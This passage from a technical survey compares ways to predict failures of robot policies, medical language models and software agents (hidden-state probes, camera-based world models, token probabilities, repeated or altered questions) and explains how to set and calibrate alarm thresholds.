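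Movement signals are also easier to transfer to another policy. ActProbe trained on GR00T's rollouts predicted π0.5's failures with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.70, depending on the kind of task. These scores are modest, but a hidden-state probe can't be applied to a policy whose hidden states have a different length.

The detectors transferred poorly to a real robot. Huang, Li and colleagues trained them in simulation and applied them to 24 recorded attempts by a humanoid robot to pick up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe was right on 11, *SAFE* on 5 and the simple plan check on 1. Always raising an alarm or never raising one, whichever was right more often, would have been right on at least 12. The paper still presents the result as successful transfer because ActProbe came first.

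### Detecting abnormal motion in surgical robots

Planned movements may look normal while the robot's grip is failing. If a needle slips in the gripper and the policy doesn't react, the next action chunk looks just like the last one. A camera near the gripper can record the slip directly.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents FoMo-FD, a detector built on this idea. The team tested it with the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot, on two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two real ones (pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a shunt). A separate imitation policy controlled the robot in each task.

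FoMo-FD learns a world model, which here predicts what the camera should show a moment later. The inputs are four recent images, in compressed form, and the next four commanded movements. Training uses only successful demonstrations, 250 for each simulated task and 100 for each real one. The world model learns to transform random noise into a plausible compressed image. To score a moment, FoMo-FD runs this process backwards from the image that the camera actually recorded and recovers the noise ε that would have produced it:

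score = ‖ε/σ‖²

σ is the usual spread of the noise. After normal motion, ε looks like ordinary noise. After a slip, the model can explain the image only with unusually large values, and the score rises.

The test set had 320 failed rollouts and 80 successful ones. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD caught 95.6% of the failures and raised false alarms in 2 of the successes (2.5%). Over four training runs, it caught an average of 93.4% of failures, with an average false alarm rate of 4.7%. With a fixed camera overlooking the scene, it caught only 46.2% of failures.

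Huang, Cai and colleagues counted a failure as caught only if the score passed its threshold at or after the start marked by human annotators. The mean delay was 0.98 seconds, ranging from 0.07 seconds for blood on the image to 3.44 seconds for a needle that started in an unusual position. Such an alarm can stop a robot from pulling further after it loses hold of tissue, but it can't prevent the robot from losing its hold, so the 95.6% isn't comparable with a prediction result.

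Comparing the signals is still useful because each kind misses different failures. The next table shows how many failures each one caught in selected groups. "Image novelty" measures how unusual a single wrist image is, based on the policy's own encoding of it, and is the closest signal in the study to a hidden-state detector. "Plan spread" measures how much several sampled action chunks vary, and "policy disagreement" compares three separately trained policies.

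| Failure | FoMo-FD, wrist | Image novelty, wrist | Plan spread | Policy disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure grasp of the needle | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Needle slips in the gripper | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Arm drifts sideways with the ring | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ring misses the post | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
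| Blood on the image (needle task) | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Camera image freezes | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All 320 failures | 95.6% | 61.9% | 29.4% | 32.2% |

The two movement-based detectors were as good as FoMo-FD at finding insecure grasps, but they missed every slip and sideways drift in the table. ActProbe, which also learns from failures, was not one of these two detectors, but it would have the same difficulty whenever the policy carries on as planned.

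The team caused 230 of the 320 failures on purpose, for example by moving the needle or altering the commands. FoMo-FD missed 3 of those and 11 (12%) of the 90 that occurred naturally, which are the better guide to ordinary use. The study did not include a probe trained on the policy's failures, so it can't show whether such a probe would have caught the slips.

### Scoring a movement by its predicted result

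In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) use images to estimate the risk of a movement before the robot makes it. They first train an image detector on successful and failed rollouts. The detector compresses the current camera images into a short list of numbers z, and a function g turns z into a risk between 0 and 1. In a failed rollout, the training label rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so the early moments, which look normal, get low risk labels.

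A second network f then learns how a planned action chunk A will change z:

predicted risk = g(z + f(z, A))

If the gripper is above a cup and the plan would push the cup over, the current risk might be 0.2 and the predicted risk 0.7. ReAP raises an alarm when either risk passes its own threshold.

The main measure gives each caught failure a credit of 1 − t/T, where t is the time of the alarm and T is the length of the rollout, and gives a missed failure no credit. The score is the average of the mean credit and the share of successful rollouts with no alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm or always raises one at the start scores 0.5. On LIBERO-10, ReAP scored 0.70 for OpenVLA and 0.78 for π0, compared with 0.62 and 0.76 for the better version of *SAFE*. On a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, ReAP scored 0.70 for π0.5 and 0.65 for Fast-WAM, another robot policy, compared with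 0.59 and 0.58 for the better version of *SAFE*.

Most of that lead came from the images. The image detector alone scored 0.67, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.63, beating *SAFE* in three of the four tests. The predictor alone scored only about 0.01 higher than the image detector. Using both scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the image detector, mainly because alarms came earlier.

Some evidence suggests that the predictor uses the planned movement. When Liu and colleagues gave it a chunk from another rollout of the same task, its score for OpenVLA fell from 0.68 to 0.62. Its score was 0.52 when they retrained it with every planned movement set to zero, but this result is less convincing. A predictor with no information about the plan could match the image detector's 0.67 by predicting no change, so the retrained version probably trained badly.

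On a real robot running π0.5, ReAP scored well above *SAFE*'s MLP at picking up cubes (0.72 against 0.57) and slightly above it at stacking plates (0.82 against 0.80). *SAFE* scored slightly higher at folding cloth (0.62 against 0.60). The score measures time to the end of the rollout rather than to the point of no return, and the main results aren't split into seen and unseen tasks. Like *SAFE*, ReAP needs failed rollouts for training.

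Hidden states do have a practical advantage in speed. In this study, π0.5 took about 67 milliseconds to plan. *SAFE* added no measurable time, and ReAP's predictor added 14 milliseconds. A detector that samples several plans and compares them needed 224 milliseconds in all, which may be too slow for a robot that has to react to a slipping object.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence in medicine

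When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, the token probability of the letter it chooses is a readily available failure signal. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared this probability with the models' stated confidence, from 0 to 100. The study tested nine models, all now outdated, on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The last two columns below show the results of having a person check every answer whose token probability is under the best-balanced threshold.

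| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Wrong answers not checked | Right answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 13% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 17% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 10% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 29% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 37% | 34% |

Token probability was a better signal than stated confidence for every model. Stated confidence was nearly useless because the models almost always gave a number above 80, whether or not they were right. Even for GPT-4o, two-thirds of the answers sent for checking would have been correct. Each threshold was chosen on the same questions used for testing, so results on new questions would be somewhat worse.

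Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not provide token probabilities in 2024, so access to this outside signal also depends on the vendor. Token probabilities work best when one token expresses the whole decision. In a free-text reply to an asthma patient, the advice to wait might be spread over three sentences, and a low token probability may reflect only a choice between two equally good words.

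Stated confidence requires only the model's text output, so it works with any hosted model. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested it on six models with 2,000 medical questions from 20 specialties. They grouped answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The gap was 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 2.5 and 13 for GPT-4o. It also varied by specialty, from 4 points for skin diseases to 14 for social and preventive medicine.

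Stated confidence can be a poor predictor of errors even when the gap between confidence and accuracy is small. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has no gap, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Boie and colleagues don't report AUROCs, so it's unclear whether newer models' stated confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

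The wording of the question may matter more than the model. Asking a model about the patient's danger, as Yamin and colleagues did for the triage cases, apparently produces a much more useful number than asking about its own reliability, although the two results come from different cases.

### Asking the model more than once

Another outside signal is agreement between repeated answers. If a model gives the same diagnosis in fourteen of fifteen runs, it is more likely to be right than if its answers split three ways. The method requires running the model several times, and it fails when the model repeats the same mistake, as ChatGPT Health did with the asthma patient.

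Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions to provoke such mistakes. In one, a patient born without a brain takes a blood thinner, and a model that follows the familiar pattern suspects a brain haemorrhage. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, answered 52% correctly, while five physicians averaged 66%. The models' answers agreed across 15 runs much more often than their accuracy justified. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 got 8 wrong in at least 11 of the 15 runs.

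The design exaggerates the problem somewhat. Kim and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero where they could, so the model always produced the most probable next word, and they varied the runs by changing the patient's age by a few days. A model that assigns an answer a probability of only 40% may then repeat it in every run. Normal random sampling would have revealed more of that uncertainty.

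Changing a question can reveal more than repeating it. In *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, Jung and Chang (2026) used a program that provides token probabilities but no hidden states. They also asked the model two altered versions of each mathematics problem. One added a redundant sentence, which should leave the answer the same, and the other changed a condition, such as "twice" to "half", which should usually change the answer. A score based mainly on whether the answers stayed the same or changed as expected had an AUROC of 0.863 over 4,497 answers, compared with 0.734 for the average token probability.

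The redundant sentence produced most of the gain. This is encouraging for medicine, because adding a harmless detail to a patient's message is easier than knowing in advance how a changed symptom should alter the advice. However, Jung and Chang tested only mathematics, and a doctor may see clinical significance in a detail that a programmer considers harmless.

### Comparing the signals on the same clinical data

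Direct comparisons with hidden states on the same clinical data are rare. The closest is *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025), which used Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B to predict sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure from the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients. The models' probabilities for "yes" and "no" had an average AUROC of 0.50, and their stated probabilities averaged 0.51, both equivalent to guessing. A classifier trained on the last layer's hidden states did much better, reaching 0.71 for sepsis with Mistral.

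The same type of classifier, trained directly on the laboratory values without a language model, did best of all. The hidden states apparently preserved only part of the information in the record. The comparison favours the two trained classifiers, because they learned from the hospital's diagnoses while the language models were given no examples. The target was the patient's illness, so this is another test of detecting danger rather than predicting the model's failures.

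For errors, we have to compare results from different papers. Liu's probe of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.61 on licensing-exam questions. Bentegeac and colleagues got 0.73 from token probability, using the same model on a larger set of questions from the same collection. But in Liu's study the model wrote out its reasoning, while in theirs it gave only the letter of its answer. Still, a team that can get token probabilities should check that a probe predicts errors better than they do before adopting it.

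Jung and Chang examined the overlap between token probabilities and a hidden-state probe on a small scale. For one model, they found 15 mathematics answers that had high token probabilities but that the probe predicted to be wrong. Five of the 15 (33%) were wrong, compared with 12% of that model's answers overall. The probe therefore seems to have found a few errors despite their high token probabilities, though five errors are too few to estimate how often this happens.

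### Agents that trust their own records

The best evidence for hidden states comes from software agents. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that choose an agent's next step from a fixed list of options, given a log of the agent's actions and a description of the current screen. In one case, the goal was to turn on Wi-Fi. The log reported success, but the screen still showed Wi-Fi as off. The model gave stopping a probability of 0.65, while a probe on its layer 20 gave a probability of about zero that the step had worked.

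The researchers built thousands of such cases, including many from real Android screens. When the log indicated success, the models' output scores distinguished failed from successful steps with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61. Linear probes reached 0.74 to 0.79 on apps excluded from their training data. A classifier that used only the input text reached 0.59 across all the phone cases, so telltale words alone don't explain the probes' performance.

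In a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, the probes and the text classifier were both perfect. Failures there left obvious phrases such as "Nothing happens", so a simple text search would have caught them without access to the model.

An experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues helps explain the gap on phones. They copied the hidden state at one layer from one version of a case into another and measured how much the decision changed. In a 32-layer model, copying the state at layer 24 carried over 60% of the screen's effect on the decision, but only 25% of the effect of the success claimed in the log. By layer 30, the figure for the claim had risen to 62%. A probe on a middle layer therefore reads the evidence from the screen before the log dominates the decision.

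The obvious outside alternative to a probe is to ask the same model a second question. The researchers made agents' actions fail at random, asked whether the last step had worked, and compared the reply with the probe's output. The probe blocked decisions to stop, proceed or buy when it classified the last step as failed.

| Share of tasks completed | Phone simulator | Household game | Web shop |
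|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Second question | 83.2% | 61.2% | 7.0% |
| Hidden-state probe | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |

The second question worked as well as the probe in two of the three settings and made results slightly worse in the third. It also increased response time by more than half, while the probe added at most 2%. On the recorded screens from real phones, where failures are harder to spot, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.71 to 0.73 and the second question's was 0.60 to 0.62. The probe still missed about a third of the failed steps.

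The probe's advantage depended on its training data. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained it on constructed cases instead of the agent's own activity, it blocked 95% of purchases in the web shop, and the agent completed only 2.5% of its tasks. Training it on a few hundred examples from the agent itself fixed this.

Only the vendor could use the probe on Jev, a hosted model in the same study. Jev's own output score had an AUROC of 0.68 on the phone cases with a true or false claim of success, and 0.52 in the web shop. The paper argues that vendors should let customers read intermediate hidden states. A vendor could instead run a probe itself and return only the score. This would keep the model's internals private, but customers would have to trust a probe they can't inspect.

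### Choosing a signal

Most teams should start with outside signals. For a robot, these are a plan check and a detector that uses a camera near the gripper. For a clinical model, they are token probabilities if the answer is a single choice, and otherwise the model's answers to slightly altered versions of the question. The team can then add hidden states to the same predictor and count how many more failures it catches at the same rate of false alarms. Hidden states are most likely to help where the output doesn't reflect evidence in the input, as with the phone agents.

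| Signal | What it needs | When it is available | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | Access to the model, labelled failures, and retraining after updates | Before the next movement or word | Unfamiliar kinds of failure, and errors that look routine inside the model |
| Planned movements (ActProbe) | Action chunks, and labelled failures for the trained version | Before the next movement | Slips and drifts while the policy carries on as planned |
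| Model of normal motion (FoMo-FD) | A well-placed camera and successful demonstrations | After the failure has begun | Failures outside the camera's view, and some misplaced objects |
| Predicted result of a movement (ReAP) | Cameras, planned movements and labelled failures | Before the next movement | Failures that neither the image nor the plan reveals |
| Token probability | An interface that provides it, and a short answer format | As the model writes the answer | Confident errors, 10 to 37% of wrong answers in the exam results above |
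| Stated confidence | Only text | After the answer | Most errors, because the stated number is nearly always high |
| Agreement between answers | Several extra runs | After the last run | Mistakes that the model repeats |
| Answers to altered questions | About two extra runs, and alterations with a known effect | After the extra runs | Mistakes that survive the alteration; untested in medicine |
| Second question about the last step | One extra question | Before the next decision | Failures that are only implicit in a long screen description |

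## Setting the alarm threshold and counting the failures it misses

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more attempts that would have succeeded. The usual way to choose a robot monitor's threshold is conformal calibration. Its standard form limits false alarms but not missed failures, which often matter more.

### A threshold from 19 successful rollouts

Huang, Cai and colleagues used the simplest version for FoMo-FD, their detector for surgical robots. For each task, they collected 19 successful rollouts, recorded the highest score in each, and sorted these 19 peaks from lowest to highest. A formula then gives the position in the list of the peak that becomes the threshold:

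position = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

N is the number of rollouts and α is the target false-alarm rate. With N = 19 and α = 0.05, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. The detector raises an alarm whenever a score in a new rollout exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the next rollout also succeeds. It causes a false alarm only if its peak is higher than the other 19. If the new rollout is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 20 peaks is equally likely, the probability of a false alarm is 1/20, or 5%. This is the only assumption, so the result holds even for a score that predicts failure poorly, but the assumption may no longer be true when the tasks change. A 5% target requires at least 19 rollouts, because with 18 the formula gives position 19, which doesn't exist. With 99 rollouts, the threshold is the fifth-highest peak,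 so a single odd rollout no longer determines it.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 rollouts that a team might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual predictors exceeded the limit even though their average met it. When the threshold is the highest of 19 peaks, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%, and a 14% chance (0.90¹⁹) that it is above 10%. A team with one calibration set can't tell whether its own rate is above 5%. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD raised two false alarms, both among the 20 successful attempts to place a ring over a post.

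This calculation does not use failures, so a detector that output random numbers would also meet the 5% limit, and it would catch about 5% of failures. With the fixed camera, FoMo-FD raised no false alarms in 80 successes but missed more than half of the failures.

### Thresholds that change over time

A constant threshold doesn't suit a running total like the score from *SAFE*'s MLP, because a threshold low enough to catch an early failure would interrupt every long success. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which introduced the monitor FIPER, describes using peak scores as simple but conservative.

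*SAFE* therefore uses a threshold that varies with time:

threshold at step t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful rollouts at step t, and h_t is a margin. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures from a graph of the objects in the scene, describes how to set the margin by finding the largest gap between each calibration rollout's score and μ_t at any step, then taking a high quantile of these gaps.

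In an invented example, successful rollouts have average scores of 2, 4 and 6 at steps 10, 20 and 30. The largest gap above the average in any of 19 calibration rollouts is 1.5, so the thresholds are 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5. A score of 5 triggers an alarm at step 10 but not at step 20. Because each rollout contributes only its largest gap, the 5% limit still applies to whole rollouts.

Small shortcuts weaken the guarantee. The average curve and the margin should come from different rollouts, because the curve lies closer to the rollouts it was computed from than to a new one. *Robot-WATCHDOG* uses an ordinary quantile, without the "+ 1" in the formula above, and so describes its error level as approximate. With 19 rollouts, the ordinary 95th percentile lies between the two highest values, so the limit on the error rate could be as high as 10% instead of 5%.

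A threshold that varies with time isn't always better. When Huang, Cai and colleagues tried one with the wrist camera, FoMo-FD's false alarms fell from 2 to 0, but the share of failures it caught fell from 95.6% to 87.5%. For a detector based on the spread of planned movements, false alarms rose from 0 to 14 in 80 successes, and the share of failures caught fell from 29% to 10%.

### Limiting missed failures

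The same argument works with failures in place of successes. Suppose a team has n past failures and notes the highest score in each, up to the last moment at which a warning would have helped. It sorts these peaks from lowest to highest and sets the alarm to go off when a score reaches the k-th lowest. A new failure of the same kind goes unwarned only if its own peak is lower than that, which puts it among the k lowest of n + 1 peaks. Every position is equally likely, so

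chance of a missed failure ≤ k / (n + 1)

The strictest choice is k = 1, which sets the threshold at the lowest peak score among past failures. With nine failures, this limits misses to 10%. A 1% limit requires at least 99 failures, because n + 1 must be at least 100. The calculation must exclude scores from after the deadline, so that late alarms don't count as catches.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) developed a limit of this kind and tested it on a driver alert system and a grasping robot. With about 50 dangerous situations in most experiments, their systems kept misses within the limit, and many set-ups raised false alarms in less than 1% of safe situations. Their driving score was the predicted distance to the nearest car, which is probably a much clearer sign of danger than a probe's output is of a robot's failure.

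Luo and colleagues also worked out the price of having too few failures. If a warning system relies only on the order of the scores and must keep misses below a rate ε, its false-alarm rate is at least

1 − (n + 1)ε

With 49 failures and a 1% limit on misses, the system has to interrupt at least half of all successes. With nine failures, it has to interrupt at least 90%.

Few teams have 99 suitable failures. A robot that fails once in ten attempts needs about 990 rollouts to produce them. *SAFE*'s real-robot data include 30 failures per task, so a separate limit for each task can't be lower than 1/31, or 3.2%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) used 25 unsafe flights of a small drone, which allow a limit no lower than 3.8%. The real patient messages that Basu and colleagues studied contained 12 hazards. Even if Qwen had mishandled all of them,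 the lowest possible limit would be 7.7%. The failures also have to resemble future ones. A team that collects 99 failures and then retrains the policy to avoid the most common kind has to collect a new set.

Even with 99 failures, the 1% limit is only an average over possible calibration sets. There is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the threshold's true miss rate is above 1%. To be 95% sure that it is not, the team needs 299 failures. Luo and colleagues add that the limit applies to each case separately, so misses may come in clusters. They consider this a minor problem for an individual driver, who will rarely face two collisions, and a more serious one for a company with a large fleet. A hospital group that uses one model everywhere has the same problem as the company.

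A strict limit on misses can also make the alarm useless. If the robot in one of the 99 failures worked sensibly until time ran out, the scores from that run may look like those from a success. With a threshold low enough to catch that failure, the alarm would interrupt most successful runs too.

### Limiting both kinds of error

Podolinsky and colleagues set a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time, then look for a threshold that satisfies both. They use a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which approves a candidate threshold only if the calibration data provide strong evidence that it meets both targets. The chance of approving a threshold that misses either target is at most 10%. If no candidate qualifies, the procedure returns no threshold.

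In 14 train-test splits of the simulated benchmark LIBERO-X, Learn-then-Test found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7, even with false-alarm limits as loose as 15 to 50%. The thresholds it did approve met both targets every time on new rollouts of familiar tasks. Conformal calibration on peak scores always returned a threshold, but it met its false-alarm target in only 57 to 71% of splits. This is roughly what one would expect, since its guarantee holds only on average. The comparison also favors Learn-then-Test, which skipped the splits with weak data. Still, finding no threshold is useful because it shows the team before deployment that its predictor isn't good enough for its targets.

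### Why an error rate per step isn't enough

A predictor outputs a new score every time a robot replans or a language model writes a token. Suppose the score exceeds the threshold in 5% of steps across successful rollouts. If these steps occur independently, a 50-step rollout has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If they all fall in the same few rollouts, the detector may interrupt only 5% of successes. The per-step rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many rollouts the detector will interrupt. In a 500-token answer, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token could interrupt 39% of good answers. Calibrating on each rollout's peak score avoids this problem because each rollout contributes only one number.

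Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, found another solution for language-model agents, which work through a task in rounds of action and feedback. They wanted to save computing time by stopping episodes that would fail, while stopping few that would succeed. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe scores the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action. The system stops the episode if the score exceeds that round's threshold.

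Two checks that each let 98% of successful episodes continue will together let through 98% if they stop the same episodes, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore set an overall limit on wrongly stopped episodes and divide it among the rounds. One round might have to let through 95% of successes and another 99%, while a round set to 100% has no check. For each round, they use past successes to find a threshold that meets its requirement with 95% confidence. They then test all 46,656 combinations of six requirements on separate episodes. Among the combinations that let through a share of successes at least two percentage points above the target, they choose the one that saves the most computing. If none qualifies, the system never stops an episode.

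In the paper, "recall" means the overall survival rate, although the word usually means the share of failures caught. A recall target of 90% requires at least 90% of the episodes that would have succeeded to survive all six checks. It sets no minimum for the share of failures stopped. That is reasonable here because a missed failure only wastes computing time, but the same target would be a poor safeguard for a robot or a patient.

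Ruan and colleagues tested three small models on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the share of generated tokens that the system saved.

| Test | Best single check, 90% target | Six checks, 90% target | Six checks, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | 35% | 17% |
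| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 30% | 47% | 27% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19% | 36% | 21% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 25% | 14% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8% | 55% | 42% |

Dividing the budget well among rounds matters a great deal, as giving every round the same requirement saved at most 8%. The best division depends on when the probe becomes reliable. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third.

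The probe on hidden states also did better than simple outside signals such as token probabilities, response length and error messages. At a 95% target, the probe saved 42% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, while the outside signals saved 10%. Adding those signals to the probe brought no further gain.

The savings somewhat overstate the benefit because they include tokens saved by wrongly stopping runs that would have succeeded. At a 90% target, an agent that would have completed 50 tasks might complete only 45. Ruan and colleagues did not test whether using the saved computing for new attempts would make up for the lost successes. The average survival rate stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target, but individual splits did worse. In a separate check with Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, up to 4 of 20 splits fell below the target with the two-point margin, and up to 12 did without it.

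A firm guarantee requires a set of successes that were not used to choose the thresholds. Ruan and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence requires at least 149 successes for a 98% target and 299 for a 99% target. These figures hold only if the episodes are independent. TextCraft has eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, and attempts at the same task probably resemble one another, so more successes are likely needed.

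### An example with 10,000 medical answers

Podolinsky and colleagues give a formula for how precision changes with the failure rate:

precision = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·f)

where π is the share of cases that fail, s is the share of failures caught, and f is the false-alarm rate.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives precisions of 92 to 97% for SingProbe-Med, the monitor for medical answers, which imply that about 70% of the test answers were harmful. A medical assistant in use should give harmful answers far less often. Suppose 5% of its answers are harmful, and the monitor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same. Of 10,000 answers, 500 are then harmful and the other 9,500 are not.

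| Limit on false alarms | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision | Error rate among answers with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 259 | 241 | 950 | 21% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 162 | 338 | 475 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 60 | 440 | 95 | 39% | 4.5% |

At the 10% setting, a clinician would have to check 1,209 answers to find 259 errors, and the alarm would still miss nearly half of the errors. At the 1% setting, the workload falls to 155 answers, but an answer with no alarm is almost as likely to be wrong as an unmonitored answer. The table counts errors flagged late as caught, so its figures apply only if the system holds each answer until the model has finished it.

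### An example with 1,000 robot rollouts

For a robot, an alarm should count as a catch only if it comes in time. The table applies the in-time detection rates that Rogers and colleagues found for OpenVLA to 1,000 rollouts by a robot that fails 10% of the time. Their robot failed about half the time, so the table assumes the rates would be the same for a more reliable robot.

| Threshold | Failures warned in time | Failures missed | False alarms | Precision |
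|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 576 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 55 | 45 | 225 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 33 | 67 | 126 | 21% |

The predictor had seen all ten tasks in training, and failures are harder to predict on unfamiliar tasks. On a real robot with an unseen task, the probe of Podolinsky and colleagues caught 26% of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. In the same 1,000 rollouts, that would mean 26 timely warnings, 74 misses and about 180 false alarms. Random alarms would have caught about 20 of the failures.

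### Choosing a threshold by cost

A more direct approach is to compare the costs of the two errors. If p is the probability of failure, an alarm is worthwhile when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

This assumes that a correct alarm avoids the whole cost of the failure. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a broken pot is ten times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever the chance of failure is above 1/11, or about 9%. If a harmful answer is 200 times as bad as a needless review, the threshold for review is about 0.5%.

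The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 9% of moments with a score of 0.09 should lead to failure. Many probes aren't calibrated because of how developers train them. Podolinsky and colleagues, for example, give failing steps more weight in the loss because they are rare. If one step in ten is labelled as failing, each failing step gets nine times the weight of any other step, and the probe learns to output 0.5 when the real chance of failure is 10%. Applying the 9% threshold to this score would stop the robot whenever the real chance was above about 1%. The team can correct for the weighting by dividing the score's odds by nine, or measure on new rollouts how often each range of scores leads to failure.

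The probabilities also have to match the failure rate in use. Suppose a score means an 80% chance of harm in a test set where 70% of answers are harmful. If only 5% of answers are harmful in use, the same score means about an 8% chance. Conformal calibration avoids these problems because it uses only the order of the scores, but it doesn't tie the chosen error rate to how bad each kind of error is.

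When the probabilities aren't reliable, a team can still compare total costs at a few thresholds. In the robot example, suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10. A threshold of 0.7 then costs 45 × 10 + 225 = 675, compared with 696 at 0.5 and 796 at 0.9. Having no monitor costs 1,000, and treating every rollout as an alarm costs 900. The monitor is worth using only if a miss costs between about 4 and 27 times as much as a false alarm. Below that range, it costs less to accept the failures, and above it, it costs less to have someone supervise every rollout.

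These calculations leave out the option of waiting. A robot still far from the point of no return can take a few more steps to get a better estimate. The benefit of a correct alarm also depends on the intervention it triggers, so Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues evaluate monitors and interventions together on a single scale, the cost of completing the task.

### A separate miss rate for severe failures

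A detector can have a low overall miss rate and still miss the failures that matter most. Suppose 5 of a robot's 100 failures involve spilling hot liquid and the other 95 involve dropping a cloth. A detector that misses all five spills and nothing else has a miss rate of 5%. FoMo-FD also missed some kinds of failure more often than others. With the wrist camera, it missed 9 of the 50 failures that involved misplaced or misaligned objects (18%) but only 5 of the other 270 (2%), for an overall miss rate of 4%.

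A team can calibrate a separate threshold for severe failures by counting only those failures in the same formula. With five spills, the lowest possible limit on the miss rate is 1/6, or 17%, and a 1% limit would require 99 spills. The team can get more examples by causing severe failures on purpose, in a simulator or with harmless materials, but these may be easier to detect than real ones, as they were for FoMo-FD.

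The same problem affects the medical example, because SingProbe-Med's detection rates combine all harmful answers. If 5 of the 500 errors were potentially fatal doses, a probe with 52% sensitivity could catch all five or none.

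## Testing the predictor when tasks, scenes or patients change

A threshold set on past attempts works only if new attempts resemble the old ones. Often they don't, because a robot gets a new task, somebody moves a lamp, or a hospital adopts a new template for its notes. Whether a predictor still works after such a change depends on what it learned to recognise, and a probe can have an excellent AUROC without having learned to recognise failure.

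A probe trained on a robot's recordings may predict failure by detecting the pots that the robot often drops, estimating the difficulty of the scene, counting steps or, if many failures happened on days when the camera lens was dirty, detecting blur. Each of these methods works on a test set drawn from the same recordings. But detecting pots doesn't help on a task without pots. If someone raises the time limit, a probe that counts steps gives false alarms in attempts that are merely slow. After someone cleans the lens, a probe that detects blur misses the failures that still happen.

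*Progress Probes $P^2$* trained linear probes only on successful attempts and could accurately tell from π0.5's hidden states how far it had got through its task. These probes are also useful monitors, performing about as well as *SAFE* or better. Because progress is so easy to read from the hidden states, any failure probe trained on them can learn to track progress instead of failure.

### A probe tested on near-copies of its training episodes

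Mahato and Ren studied the effects of degraded camera images. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, 20 times each, and altered only the image that the policy received. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced successes from 57 to 17 in 100 episodes.

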